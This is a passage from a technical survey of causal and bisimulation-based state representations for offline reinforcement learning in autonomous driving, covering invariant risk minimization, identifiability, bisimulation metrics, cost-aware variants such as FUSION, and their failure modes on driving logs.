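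The penalty is positive whenever scaling the prediction up or down would reduce the error in some environment. For a prediction from the brake gauge alone, the best scale is 20/21 in one environment and 40/41 in the other, so no useful prediction of this kind has zero penalty in both.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on coloured images of handwritten digits. The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy on the test, and IRM reached 66.9%. A model that ignores colour could reach at most 75%, because the researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels.

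### Direct causes of reward, cost and next state

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The effects that matter to a driving policy are the reward, the cost and the next state.

A representation has to include the direct causes of reward and cost, and also the causes of those causes. Whether the car is colliding now depends only on where the vehicles are, but their speed determines where they will be a moment later and therefore affects later collisions. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* about a pole balanced on a cart. Position and angle determine the current reward, but predicting the total reward also requires the velocities.

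Whether a feature counts as causal also depends on which effect a researcher starts from, such as the driver's action or a collision. A pedestrian whom the driver failed to notice did not influence the driver's action but may well cause a collision. A billboard that drivers slow down to read causes their action, even though a policy has no reason to slow down for it.

To draw the arrows in a causal graph, a researcher needs recorded variables with a physical meaning, such as distances and speeds, and either interventions or assumptions that replace them. A *hard* intervention fixes a variable regardless of its usual causes. Deng and colleagues explain that a *soft* intervention changes how the variable behaves but preserves some of its dependence on those causes. Time stamps also help, since an effect cannot precede its cause. A later section covers methods that learn a causal graph from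 a log.

### States that lead to the same future

*Bisimulation* treats two states as equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent next states. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a dishwashing robot can ignore the kitchen wallpaper. In driving, the safety costs must also match, or bisimulation could group a safe state with a dangerous one that earns the same reward.

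The definition does not require a causal graph, but it refers to every action, and a log contains only the actions that drivers took. Suppose drivers always brake gently on both a dry approach and an icy one. The recorded outcomes may look the same, although hard braking would stop the car on the dry approach and make it skid on the icy one.

### True variables behind the sensor data

Hidden variables are *identifiable* if the data determine what they are, apart from harmless relabelling. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition:

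$$Z_j=\psi_j\big(Z^{*}_{\pi(j)}\big)\quad\text{for every } j .$$

Here Z_j is a number the encoder outputs, Z* are the true variables, π puts them in some order, and each ψ_j is an invertible function. For example, one output might be the logarithm of the gap to the car ahead, but nobody could know beforehand which output. A weaker version recovers only blocks of variables, such as the position and speed of the car ahead mixed together but separate from the weather.

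Identifiability separates the variables but does not determine which ones a policy should use. A perfectly identified representation of a street still contains the colour of the sky, and a policy can still learn to use it. Identifiability is also the most demanding of the four properties, because ordinary recordings are never enough to identify the variables without extra information or assumptions.

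### Four hard cases

The table applies each definition to four features of a traffic scene. For invariant prediction, the outcome is the driver's next action. For the causal graph and the grouping of states, the outcomes are the reward, cost and next state.

| Feature | Invariant prediction | Causal graph | Grouping of states | Identifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego car's brake indicator | Often kept | Dropped | Dropped if the state shows what the car is doing | Hard to separate from the braking itself |
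| Brake lights of the car ahead | Kept | Dropped, even if they are the only warning | Kept if they help to predict the next state | Own coordinate |
| Ego speed | Kept | Kept | Kept | Own coordinate |
| Billboard near one junction | May be kept | Dropped | Dropped if the state shows the junction | Own coordinate if it varies separately from the junction |

Invariant prediction fails to exclude the brake indicator because the indicator behaves much the same way everywhere. If a braking episode lasts L frames on average, the driver is still braking in the next frame in about 1 − 1/L of the frames with the light on. With averages of 20 frames in one city and 50 in another, the shares are 95% and 98%. A strict statistical test would detect the difference given enough data, but the IRM penalty for it would be small. If the averages were equal, a rule based on the light alone would pass the test.

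When the driver ahead presses the brake pedal, the car slows and its brake lights come on. The lights don't cause the slowing, but removing them from the state for that reason would discard an early warning, unless the state also records the other car's braking. Calling the lights "spurious" is therefore misleading. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) avoids the word because researchers often apply it to any feature that correlates with the outcome without causing it, including features that the outcome causes.

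Ego speed belongs in the representation under all four definitions. A car decelerating at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 40 metres from 20 metres per second. But ego speed is also the feature behind the inertia problem in CARLA. A policy can learn the wrong rule from a representation that contains the right variables, so meeting any of the four definitions does not rule out the inertia problem.

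IRM can fail to exclude the billboard because its definition compares environments only at feature values that occur in all of them. If the billboard stands in just one city, there is nothing to compare it with, and the policy can learn to brake whenever it appears. Grouping states avoids this only if the state describes the junction in some other way, because otherwise the billboard is the best available sign that a junction is coming.

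### Invariant prediction for block decision processes

Zhang and colleagues connect invariant prediction to the grouping of states. They assume a *block decision process*, in which hidden states produce the observations and each observation can come from only one hidden state. All environments share the hidden states, their dynamics and the rewards, but the same state may look different in each. For their theory, they also assume that variables influence one another only from one time step to the next, and that each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable.

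Under these assumptions, the variables that directly determine the reward, and all their ancestors in the causal graph, give a valid grouping of states in every environment, including new ones. The linear version of the method finds these variables by working backwards from the reward. In a hypothetical driving example, it would first run the test of Peters and colleagues on the reward and find that it depends on the gap to the car ahead. It would then run the same test on the next gap, which depends on the present gap and the speeds of the two cars, and then on each of those speeds. The procedure stops when it finds no new variables. It leaves out billboards, provided the environments vary enough to show that billboards don't affect the reward.

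The nonlinear version works on images, where no one has listed the variables. One encoder, φ, is common to all environments and should capture the relevant state. Each environment also has an encoder of its own for everything else. Learned dynamics models predict both parts one step ahead, a decoder rebuilds the next image from them, and another network predicts the reward from the shared part. Finally, a classifier C tries to guess from the shared part which environment the image came from, while φ learns to keep it guessing. The full objective is

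$$J = J_D+\alpha_R J_R-\alpha_C H\big(C(\phi)\big),$$

where J_D is the error in the rebuilt image, J_R the error in the reward, and H the classifier's uncertainty.

In a small linear test with three training environments, the method correctly discarded one of three variables. A predictor using the other two had no error when the researchers set the discarded variable to new values, whereas the error of an ordinary regression grew without limit. The nonlinear version learned from a simulated running robot in front of two background colours, and predicted its movements against new colours better than a model trained on the pooled data. When the camera angle changed, its errors grew, but more slowly than those of the alternatives. The paper does not test driving, and in its reinforcement learning experiment the agent collected new experience during training.

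The classifier is a serious weakness for driving. Cars ahead may be 10 metres away on average in a city log and 50 metres away in a motorway log, so the classifier can use the gap to identify the environment. To prevent this, the encoder has to discard information about the gap, which is a real cause of collisions. Arjovsky and colleagues raise this objection to all methods that force features to have the same distribution everywhere, because a true cause may be more common in one environment than in another. IRM requires only that the outcome depend on the features in the same way in every environment.

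### Invariant Causal Imitation Learning

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) adapts this design to behaviour cloning. It splits each observation into s, the direct causes of the expert's action, and η, the rest. The expert's rule and the dynamics of s are the same in all environments, while η can behave differently in each. The method requires that the log record everything that influenced the expert and that the environments differ only through interventions on η.

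Training combines five objectives:

- An environment classifier tries to recognise the environment from s, and the encoder learns to defeat it.
- Dynamics models predict the next s and η, and a decoder rebuilds the next observation from them, so that the two parts together keep what is needed to predict it.
- Another network estimates how much information s and η share, and the encoders reduce that amount.
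- The policy copies the expert's action from s alone.
- An *energy* model, trained beforehand, gives low values to observations like the expert's and high values to others. The method predicts the observation that would follow the policy's own action and trains the policy to keep its energy low.

The energy term guards against distribution shift without any trial runs, because it needs only the learned dynamics.

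Bica and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks, using 1 to 20 demonstrations from each of two training environments. In three tasks, they added copies of some state variables, multiplied by 1 in one environment and by 2 in the other, then drew the multiplier at random between −1 and 1 for the test. In the fourth, they rotated the picture. The method consistently beat four imitation methods and versions of them with an IRM penalty. They also used hospital records, adding a false feature that matched the doctor's ventilation decision with probability 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.8 in the test. The method matched 85.5% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 78.3% for plain cloning and 79.4% for the best alternative.

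In all these tests, the researchers built the false features to change between training environments. A brake indicator does not change in this way, so the classifier learns little from it. Training therefore does little to make the encoder remove the indicator from s, and the cloning objective favours keeping it. Bica and colleagues mention changing scenery and weather as suitable driving examples but ran no driving experiments. The section on FUSION gives the method's scores in a driving simulator.

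Representing the causes of the expert's action also has a safety drawback, because a hazard that the driver overlooked can end up in η, which the policy does not receive as input. Zhang and colleagues start from the reward instead, and their representation would keep such a hazard if the reward or an added cost reflects the danger.

### How many environments are enough?

Two environments were enough for the coloured digits, but Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this is unusual. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of d other features to the label varies with the environment. If the input is a linear mixture of all these features, IRM is certain to find the right predictor only when there are more than d environments. Otherwise, some predictor that uses the varying features satisfies the IRM constraint exactly and has a lower training error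 than the right one.

Such a predictor uses a weighted sum of the varying features, with weights chosen so that the sum has the same relation to the label in every training environment. Each environment adds one equation and each feature adds one unknown weight, so a solution generally exists when there are at least as many features as environments. A model trained on a log from three cities could therefore still learn a false rule if buildings, road paint, parked cars and sky colour all vary between them. The digits had only one misleading feature, colour, which may be why two environments worked so well.

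When features are mixed nonlinearly, even many training environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features for inputs close to the training data and all the features for other inputs. It therefore uses only the stable features on nearly all the training examples, and the IRM penalty is almost zero. In a sufficiently different environment, the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training, and it can be wrong almost every time if the varying correlations reverse. Preventing this requires training environments that cover the conditions in use, and then ordinary training should do about as well as IRM.

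The result shows that the objective allows such a predictor, but not how often training would produce one. In experiments by Bica and colleagues, adding the IRM penalty to existing imitation methods generally failed to improve them and made training less stable.

### Recovering hidden variables

Too little variation is also a problem for identifiability. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that observations alone cannot reveal a set of independent hidden variables. Suppose two hidden variables, a and b, are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. Models built on either pair can produce exactly the same images, so it is impossible to determine which pair is real from any number of images. The proof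 also covers other distributions.

The theorem does not rule out methods that make suitable assumptions about the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six existing methods on seven sets of simple images. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true variables. Better separation also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks.

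Later work gets the missing information from changes between environments, the cleanest of which are hard interventions. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reviews a result that if all the relations are linear, one hard intervention on each hidden variable identifies the variables up to scale, along with their graph. Applying this result to a driving log would require recordings in which somebody fixed the speed of the car ahead regardless of traffic, then did the same for every other variable.

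*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) requires much less control. Its environments may involve soft interventions on several variables at once, and the method doesn't require knowing which variables changed. The sensor data can be almost any smooth, invertible function of the hidden variables. The full graph can then be recovered, but a learned variable may still be mixed with any direct cause that also directly affects everything the variable affects. For example, if traffic density influences both speed and following distance, and speed influences only following distance, the learned "speed" may be a blend of speed and density.

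The theorem compensates by requiring many environments: 2n + m + 1 sufficiently different ones to separate n variables with m links between them, and more to determine the direction of the links. Three variables in a chain require nine environments, and 20 variables with 30 links require 71. These numbers are sufficient for the proof, so fewer might be enough in practice. The theorem also assumes that every combination of values can occur, which excludes a brake indicator that is on exactly when the car is braking.

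Some of the newest results replace one requirement with another. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a method for hidden variables whose linear relations vary in strength with an observed context. The method recovers the variables up to order and scale, but it needs a reference context in which none of them causally influences another. In traffic, that would be something like a recording in which no car reacts to any other.

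*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that 30 earlier identifiability results follow from a single scheme. In each case, the encoder must preserve the information in the data and respect some known regularity, such as a group of variables that keeps the same distribution in two environments. The regularity need not be causal, but determining which recovered variables affect which others requires causal assumptions. A representation that correctly separates speed from weather may therefore not be enough to determine which affects the other.

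### What counts as an environment in a driving log?

Most driving logs do not come sorted into environments, and splitting a log at random does not help, because both halves have the same distribution and every correlation looks stable. Peters and colleagues allow a split on any variable that is not an effect of the outcome, such as one fixed before the outcome occurs. In a study of braking, sorting trips by how hard the driver braked would break this rule and could create false relations.

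City is an obvious choice of environment because buildings, signs and road layout vary between cities. It works well for predicting the next state, since cars obey the same physics everywhere. It is less suitable for predicting the driver's action if local rules or customs differ, because the same causes then lead to different actions.

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe a car trained in sunny California that learns to associate a blue sky with safety. Changes in weather can break this sort of link, so comparing sunny and overcast days would expose it. But rain and ice also lengthen stopping distances, which changes the relation between braking and the next state unless the representation includes road grip.

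Splitting the data by driver has the opposite strengths to splitting it by city. Drivers respond differently to the same scene, which violates the assumptions of imitation methods such as that of Bica and colleagues. This variety helps a method that predicts costs or next states from the scene and the action, because it shows what happens when people act differently in similar situations. This holds only if the log records the reasons for each driver's choices.

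Traffic density changes how often real hazards occur. IRM can tolerate this, but a method with an environment classifier may discard information about the hazards. The number of cars close to the ego vehicle also depends partly on how its driver has been driving, so it is safer to split the data into environments using the density measured by a roadside sensor before the trip.

Combining the splits for four cities, three kinds of weather and three levels of traffic gives 36 environments. But if each condition shifts the misleading features by a fixed amount, regardless of the other conditions, these environments supply only about eight independent constraints in the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Each combination also has less data, and some, such as heavy traffic in a snowstorm, may rarely occur.

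None of these splits helps much with the brake indicator. A useful second environment would contain cars with a faulty or covered light. An engineer could create one by switching the light on and off at random in some of the recordings, but would first have to suspect that the light is a problem.

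## Treating states as alike when they lead to the same rewards and costs

Bisimulation compares states by the rewards, costs and next states that follow from them, so it does not require sorting a log into environments. A driving log contains the next states, and researchers can compute the rewards and costs from it. The aim is to train an encoder that gives similar representations to traffic scenes that lead to the same outcomes, however different they look.

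### From equivalence to distance

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, start from the exact definition. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group satisfy, for every action a,

$$r(s_1,a)=r(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(G\mid s_1,a)=P(G\mid s_2,a)\ \text{ for every group } G .$$

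Here P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state falls in group G. The next states need not be identical, only in the same group. For example, two scenes that differ in the colour of a parked car lead to next scenes that also differ in its colour, but this difference is harmless if colour never affects a reward.

An exact match is too strict for driving, where a difference of a millimetre per second in speed would put two states in different groups. A *bisimulation metric* replaces the yes-or-no rule with a distance:

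$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big[(1-c)\,\big|r(s_1,a)-r(s_2,a)\big|+c\,W\big(P(\cdot\mid s_1,a),P(\cdot\mid s_2,a);d\big)\Big].$$

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into the other, where the effort of moving probability between two states is the amount moved times the distance d between them. Since d therefore appears on both sides of the formula, one can compute it by starting from a guess and applying the formula repeatedly. *MICo* (2021) restates the result that, with suitable weights, the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states.

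### One policy in place of every action

The maximum over actions is the difficult part. It requires the outcome of every possible steering and acceleration command in both states, and it does not scale to camera images. Most learned versions therefore follow a single policy π:

$$d^{\pi}(s_1,s_2)=\big|r^{\pi}_{s_1}-r^{\pi}_{s_2}\big|+\gamma\,W\big(P^{\pi}_{s_1},P^{\pi}_{s_2};d^{\pi}\big),$$

where r^π is the average reward when π chooses the action, and P^π the resulting distribution of next states. This is much easier to estimate, but it guarantees less. A small distance now means that the two states have similar values under π, and some other policy might do well in one and badly in the other.

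Zhang, McAllister and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called deep bisimulation for control (DBC). It trains an encoder φ so that the distance between two encoded states, z = φ(s), matches the bisimulation distance. For a pair of recorded moments i and j, the loss is

$$\Big(\|z_i-z_j\|_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid \bar z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot\mid \bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2 .$$

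A learned model P̂ predicts the next encoded state as a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ. The bar over z means that this part of the formula acts as a fixed target and does not itself change the encoder. For bell curves, the version of the Wasserstein distance written W₂ has a simple form:

$$W_2^2=\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2+\big\|\Sigma_i^{1/2}-\Sigma_j^{1/2}\big\|_F^2 .$$

Suppose two moments have rewards that differ by 0.2 and predicted next states that are 0.5 apart. With γ = 0.95, the target distance is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.675. If the encoder currently places the moments 0.9 apart, training moves them closer together.

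DBC's driving test used a simulated motorway in CARLA with 20 other vehicles and five cameras on the car's roof. After 100,000 training steps, DBC drove an average of 179 metres per episode, compared with 123 for a policy trained directly on the images and 107 for DeepMDP. DeepMDP's encoder learns to predict rewards and its own next output. Its crashes were less violent than DBC's, with an average intensity of 1,958 compared with 2,673.

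That result may be partly due to the reward, which subtracted one metre of progress for every 10,000 newton-seconds of impact. A 1,500-kilogram car that hits a wall at 10 metres per second and stops would lose 1.5 metres for the impact, plus whatever progress it could have made afterwards. A distance based on such a reward gives the impact itself very little weight.

### Adding the cost

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, give danger its own term. Their definition groups two states only if every action also has the same cost in both, and their distance, used to train the driving method FUSION, is

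$$d^{\pi}(s_1,s_2)=\mathbb{E}_{a_1,a_2\sim\pi}\Big[|r_1-r_2|+\lambda\,|c_1-c_2|+\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid s_1,a_1),\hat p(\cdot\mid s_2,a_2)\big)\Big].$$

Here r₁ and c₁ are the reward and cost of action a₁ in state s₁, and likewise for the other state. The multiplier λ sets how much a difference in cost counts. Cost is a weighted sum of collisions, road departures, and how far the car exceeds a speed limit. The encoder loss has the same form as DBC's, with this distance as the target.

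A separate term also preserves information that is irrelevant to the reward. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues show that a bisimulation representation can serve a new task if the causes of the new reward are among the causes of the old one. An encoder trained on a walking robot also worked for standing and running, but it would not be expected to work for picking up objects, because the walking reward did not depend on them. By the same logic, an encoder trained only on progress may omit information that a policy needs to avoid a pedestrian. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports a related failure in a small grid world that contains water hazards. After early failures, agents that learned from reward alone became so cautious that they avoided the water but did not finish the task.

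The formula should discard a billboard if the policy ignores it. When two scenes differ only in the billboard, their rewards and costs match, so the distance between them comes entirely from the next scenes, which again differ at most in the billboard. If D is the largest distance between any two such scenes, then D can be no more than γD, and since γ is below 1, D must be zero.

The encoder has to keep information about a pedestrian who is about to step into the road, because the pedestrian changes the outcome whether or not the policy brakes. If it brakes, the car makes less progress than it would on an empty road, so the rewards differ. If it does not brake and the car hits the pedestrian 20 steps later, the collision adds λ × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36λ, to the distance.

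The billboard argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the next scenes are compared after encoding, as in DBC. The exact definition in Lin and colleagues' paper requires the same probability of every individual next state, which a billboard that stays in view would violate. The second is that the policy ignores the billboard. If the recorded drivers slow down to read it, their rewards differ with and without it, and the distance under their policy separates scenes that have the billboard from scenes that don't. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that, in general, the distance over all actions removes irrelevant noise, while the distance under one policy is sure to do so only if the policy does not react to the noise. Even an optimal policy can react to it, because it may use the noise to choose between equally good actions.

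Distances between states also differ in whether they average rewards before or after subtracting them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise distances that average first. In their example, a policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability in each of two states, but through different actions, and the distance is zero. For costs, averaging first would give no difference between a state where half the drivers crash, at a cost of 1, and a state where everyone speeds, at a cost of 0.5. Lin and colleagues subtract first and then average, which gives a cost difference of 0.5 in this case.

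Subtracting first can place a state at a nonzero distance from itself, which no encoder can reproduce. If drivers at a junction wait half the time for a reward of 0 and go the other half for a reward of 1, the rewards in two independent draws from that state differ by 0.5 on average, so the formula places the state at least 0.5 from itself. This error grows as the driving in a log becomes more varied, but the method otherwise needs varied driving.

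### A parked truck and an empty crossing

Offline, π can only be the behaviour policy, because the data contains rewards and costs only for actions that somebody took. Suppose cautious drivers stop both behind a parked truck and at an empty pedestrian crossing. They lose the same amount of progress in both cases, and nothing goes wrong. For simplicity, each recording ends when the car stops.

| Action | Cost at the truck | Cost at the crossing | Contribution of cost to the distance |
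|---|---|---|---|
| Brake (every recorded driver) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive on (no recorded driver) | 1 | 0 | λ |

Under the logged policy, the distance between the two states is zero. If the formula compared every action, the distance would be at least λ. An encoder that fits the logged distance perfectly may place the truck and the crossing at the same point, and then no policy that acts on the encoding can treat them differently.

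This does no harm while the policy brakes in both places, but it can once offline reinforcement learning searches for a policy that outperforms the drivers. If one driver in ten rolls through the empty crossing and gains an extra reward of 1, the distance between the states rises only to 0.1, so a slightly inaccurate encoder can still merge them. In the merged state, driving on has a higher recorded reward than braking and a recorded cost of zero, so the policy could learn to drive into the truck. Pessimism about rare actions offers limited protection because driving on does occur in the data.

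Raising λ does not solve the problem. If one driver in a thousand hits the truck, the average cost difference is 0.001, which contributes 0.001λ to the distance. Multiplying λ by a thousand would restore the missing weight, but it would also multiply the contribution of every difference in speeding, which is far more common in a log than crashing. If no driver hits the truck, the cost difference is zero and λ has no effect. The cost term is therefore only as good as the log's coverage of unsafe actions, and a log from careful professional drivers is the worst case. Lin and colleagues assume their data come from drivers of mixed quality, so the method is more plausible for their data than for a log from careful drivers.

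DBC avoids this problem because it learns online, where crashing into the truck would teach it to represent the two states differently. An offline method needs another source for the missing cost, such as a written definition of a collision and a model that predicts where the car would go if it kept driving.

### Zero training error with wrong distances

In the truck example, the distance is correct for the logged policy but unsuitable for improving on it. In *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) identify a separate problem, which is that training on a finite log may not find the correct distance for the logged policy. They wanted to explain why bisimulation methods had succeeded online but done markedly worse than other representation methods on offline tasks.

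Training cannot compare a learned distance G with the true one, which nobody knows. It reduces a *residual* instead, the mismatch between the two sides of the recursive formula:

$$\epsilon(s_i,s_j)=\Big|\,G(s_i,s_j)-\big(|r_i-r_j|+\gamma\,G(s'_i,s'_j)\big)\Big| .$$

This is a sound substitute if the data cover everything the policy can reach. The error in the distance is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average residual, or 20 times it when γ = 0.95, so if the residual is zero everywhere, the distances are correct.

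Their counterexample contains two recorded steps. One leads from s_i to s_i′ and the other from s_j to s_j′, both with zero reward, and the log contains nothing about what happens after the two next states. If all later rewards are zero too, the true distance between s_i and s_j is zero. But suppose the network assigns a distance of C to this pair and C/γ to the pair of next states. The residual is then

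$$\big|\,C-(0+\gamma\cdot C/\gamma)\,\big|=0,$$

while the error is C, which can be any positive number. With γ = 0.95, a network could place the first pair 10 apart and the next pair 10.53 apart, and training would have nothing to correct.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous for driving. If one of two clips ends just before a crash, the network can set both distances to zero, again with no residual, and treat the approach to a crash as equivalent to an ordinary stretch of road. This resembles the way ordinary offline learning overestimates actions, since in both cases the training target includes a number that is never compared with the data. Zang and colleagues make the connection precise by showing that the bisimulation update is a Bellman update in a larger decision process whose states are pairs of the original ones.

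Their remedy, *expectile regression*, changes how training averages over recorded actions. Let ε̂ be the target distance minus the current distance. The new loss is

$$\tau\,[\hat\epsilon]_+^2+(1-\tau)\,[-\hat\epsilon]_+^2 ,$$

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. With τ = 0.5, this is the usual squared error. With a higher τ, distances that are too small incur a larger penalty than distances that are too large. As τ approaches 1 in a world without randomness, the result approaches the maximum over actions, restricted to actions that occur in the log.

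Using an expectile instead of the ordinary average recovers part of what the fixed-policy distance loses, and could in principle give more weight to rare collisions with the truck. If one driver in a thousand hits it, the ordinary average gives the cost term a weight of 0.001λ. An expectile applied to that term alone gives about 0.0023λ for τ = 0.7 and 0.5λ for τ = 0.999. Zang and colleagues used τ = 0.6 and 0.7 in their main experiments, and at those settings the effect on very rare events would be small. An unsafe action missing from the log would still get no weight.

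The new loss also does not rule out the two-step counterexample. A residual of zero stays zero under any weighting, so the support for expectiles comes mainly from the experiments.

### The scale of the rewards

Zang and colleagues found that the scale of the rewards mattered as much as the missing data. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, distances between states can be as large as 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. SimSR, one of the two methods they modified, measures distance by the angle between two encoded states, which the paper treats as giving a maximum distance of 1. The encoder is then trained to match distances it cannot produce. In their tests, its features collapsed into fewer effective dimensions, and SimSR failed on almost every dataset of simulated robots whose states were described by numbers.

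The fix is to rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1 and multiply their differences by 1 − γ, which caps the distance at 1. A smaller multiplier would also keep the distance below 1, but it would loosen the bound on errors in the value estimates, so the largest multiplier that maintains the cap is best. MICo, the other modified method, does not need a capped distance, and rescaling tended to hurt it. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) had earlier proposed limiting the size of the encodings to prevent similar failures in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*.

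A cost term makes the scale harder to set because the largest possible distance then also depends on λ and the size of the costs. FUSION's encoder avoids SimSR's problem because its distance has no upper limit, but a large λ can still make the cost differences outweigh the rest of the target.

For the image-based tests, Zang and colleagues trained encoders on eight datasets of a simulated cheetah or walking robot, then used offline reinforcement learning to train a policy on each encoder's output. The table gives total scores over the eight datasets.

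| Method | Original | With the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SimSR (expectile and reward scaling) | 3,507 | 4,043 |
| MICo (expectile only) | 2,715 | 3,253 |
| Best of four other representation methods | 3,571 | – |

The rows of the published table actually add up to 4,099 and 3,247 for the two modified methods, which does not change their ranking. About half of MICo's gain came from a single cheetah dataset. The modified SimSR had the best total, but it scored 580 on the expert-only walking data, where the best competing method scored 850. On the robots whose states were given as numbers, SimSR with reward scaling equalled a policy trained without a learned representation, and it needed the expectile to do better.

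### Does the distance loss do the work?

Higher scores do not show that an encoder has learned the right distances, because these methods also train it in other ways. Luo and colleagues tested five bisimulation-type methods and two simpler ones on simulated robot tasks in 370 combinations of task and distraction, such as random numbers added to the state or videos playing in the background. They also measured directly how well each encoder ignored the distraction. If P is the average distance between encodings of the same underlying state with different distractions, and N the average distance between encodings of randomly chosen states, their *denoising factor* is

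$$\frac{N-P}{N+P}.$$

A perfect encoder scores 1, and an encoder for which P and N are equal scores 0.

DBC consistently performed worst. DeepMDP has no distance loss, but with layer normalisation (a standard rescaling of a network's internal outputs) it performed about as well as SimSR, the best method on tasks with numerical states. On a simulated running task, normalisation raised DeepMDP's score from 348 to 776, while SimSR scored about 760 with or without it. To isolate the effect of each loss, Luo and colleagues also trained separate encoders that had no influence on the policy. Training an encoder to predict its own next output removed more noise than training it to match distances, and adding the distance loss generally brought no further improvement.

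DBC outperformed DeepMDP on the simulated motorway, which does not fit well with these findings, but that comparison used one task and three training runs per method. The larger study weakens the case for the distance loss, but it did not include driving, costs or offline data. Its distractions also evolved independently of the agent and the task, unlike a brake indicator or a driver's habitual lane. An encoder could therefore ignore every background video and still rely on a false correlation. FUSION trains the same network to predict next states, costs and rewards, so the results make it unclear how much the bisimulation term adds.

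Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to improve the distance by comparing pairs of states and actions, and by adjusting the balance between immediate rewards and later states during training instead of fixing it in advance. Replacing the distances in MICo and SimSR with this one improved learning on simulated robots. However, those agents collected their own experience, so the experiments do not test what happens when the log lacks the dangerous action.

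### Separate representations for reward and cost

A single distance combines reward and cost in one representation. Yang, Xu and Zhang (2025) argue in *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation* that this creates too many unfamiliar situations, because the features that matter for reward and those that matter for cost can occur in many different combinations. For instance, a log might contain 20 kinds of road layout that determine progress and 20 arrangements of nearby traffic that determine danger. These make 400 combinations, many of which may never appear in the log, but a policy that represents layout and traffic separately needs to recognise only the 20 layouts and the 20 arrangements.

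State decoupling with Q-supervised contrastive representation (SDQC) builds one representation for reward and another for cost, and uses both to make decisions. *Contrastive* training pulls the encodings of similar examples together and pushes the others apart. SDQC uses estimated Q-values to determine which states are similar, so it does not need a model of the next state, which bisimulation methods usually need.

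Yang and colleagues prove that their representation is coarser than bisimulation, meaning it merges more states, and still preserves the optimal policy. For example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 now is worth the same as a reward of 1.053 one step later. Bisimulation separates two states with these rewards because their immediate rewards differ, but a representation based on long-run values can merge them. Having fewer distinct states should provide more recorded examples of each and improve performance in unfamiliar scenes.

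On DSRL, a benchmark for learning safe policies offline, SDQC achieved almost zero safety violations in more than half of the tasks, while the best earlier algorithm did so in a quarter. SDQC also generalised better to unseen environments. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the benchmark's 38 datasets, which come from two collections of simulated robot tasks and the driving simulator MetaDrive. Because the task count combines robot and driving tasks, it is good evidence for the general method but weaker evidence for how well it works in traffic.

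If the log contains no unsafe events, a separate cost representation still has no training signal for distinguishing the truck from the crossing. If the log contains a few, the separation should at least keep common differences in reward from obscuring them. SDQC also depends on accurate Q-values, which are hardest to estimate for actions missing from the log.

Later work separates reward from cost in the planner instead of the representation. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a diffusion model to generate trajectories that fit a given cost limit by gradually removing noise. A separate reward model then steers the trajectory towards higher reward within the safe region. The operator can change the cost limit without retraining, which SDQC's representations alone do not allow.

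Wang, Wang and colleagues propose Causal Bisimulation Modeling, which selects the variables relevant to a task instead of comparing whole states. It does this by learning the causal links among the variables and from the variables to the reward. In driving, such a method could learn from other recorded collisions that the gap to an obstacle affects cost, and apply this to the truck even if nobody in the log had hit one, provided it learned the links correctly from the log.

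## Learning a causal graph of how states change

A *world model* predicts the next state from the present state and action. A planner can use a good world model to evaluate manoeuvres that no recorded driver tried, such as driving on towards the parked truck. World models are usually networks in which every input can affect every output. When trained on a log, such a network can learn the drivers' habits as if they were facts about how cars behave. The methods in this section first identify which variables affect which others, then remove all other connections from the network.

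### How a world model picks up habits

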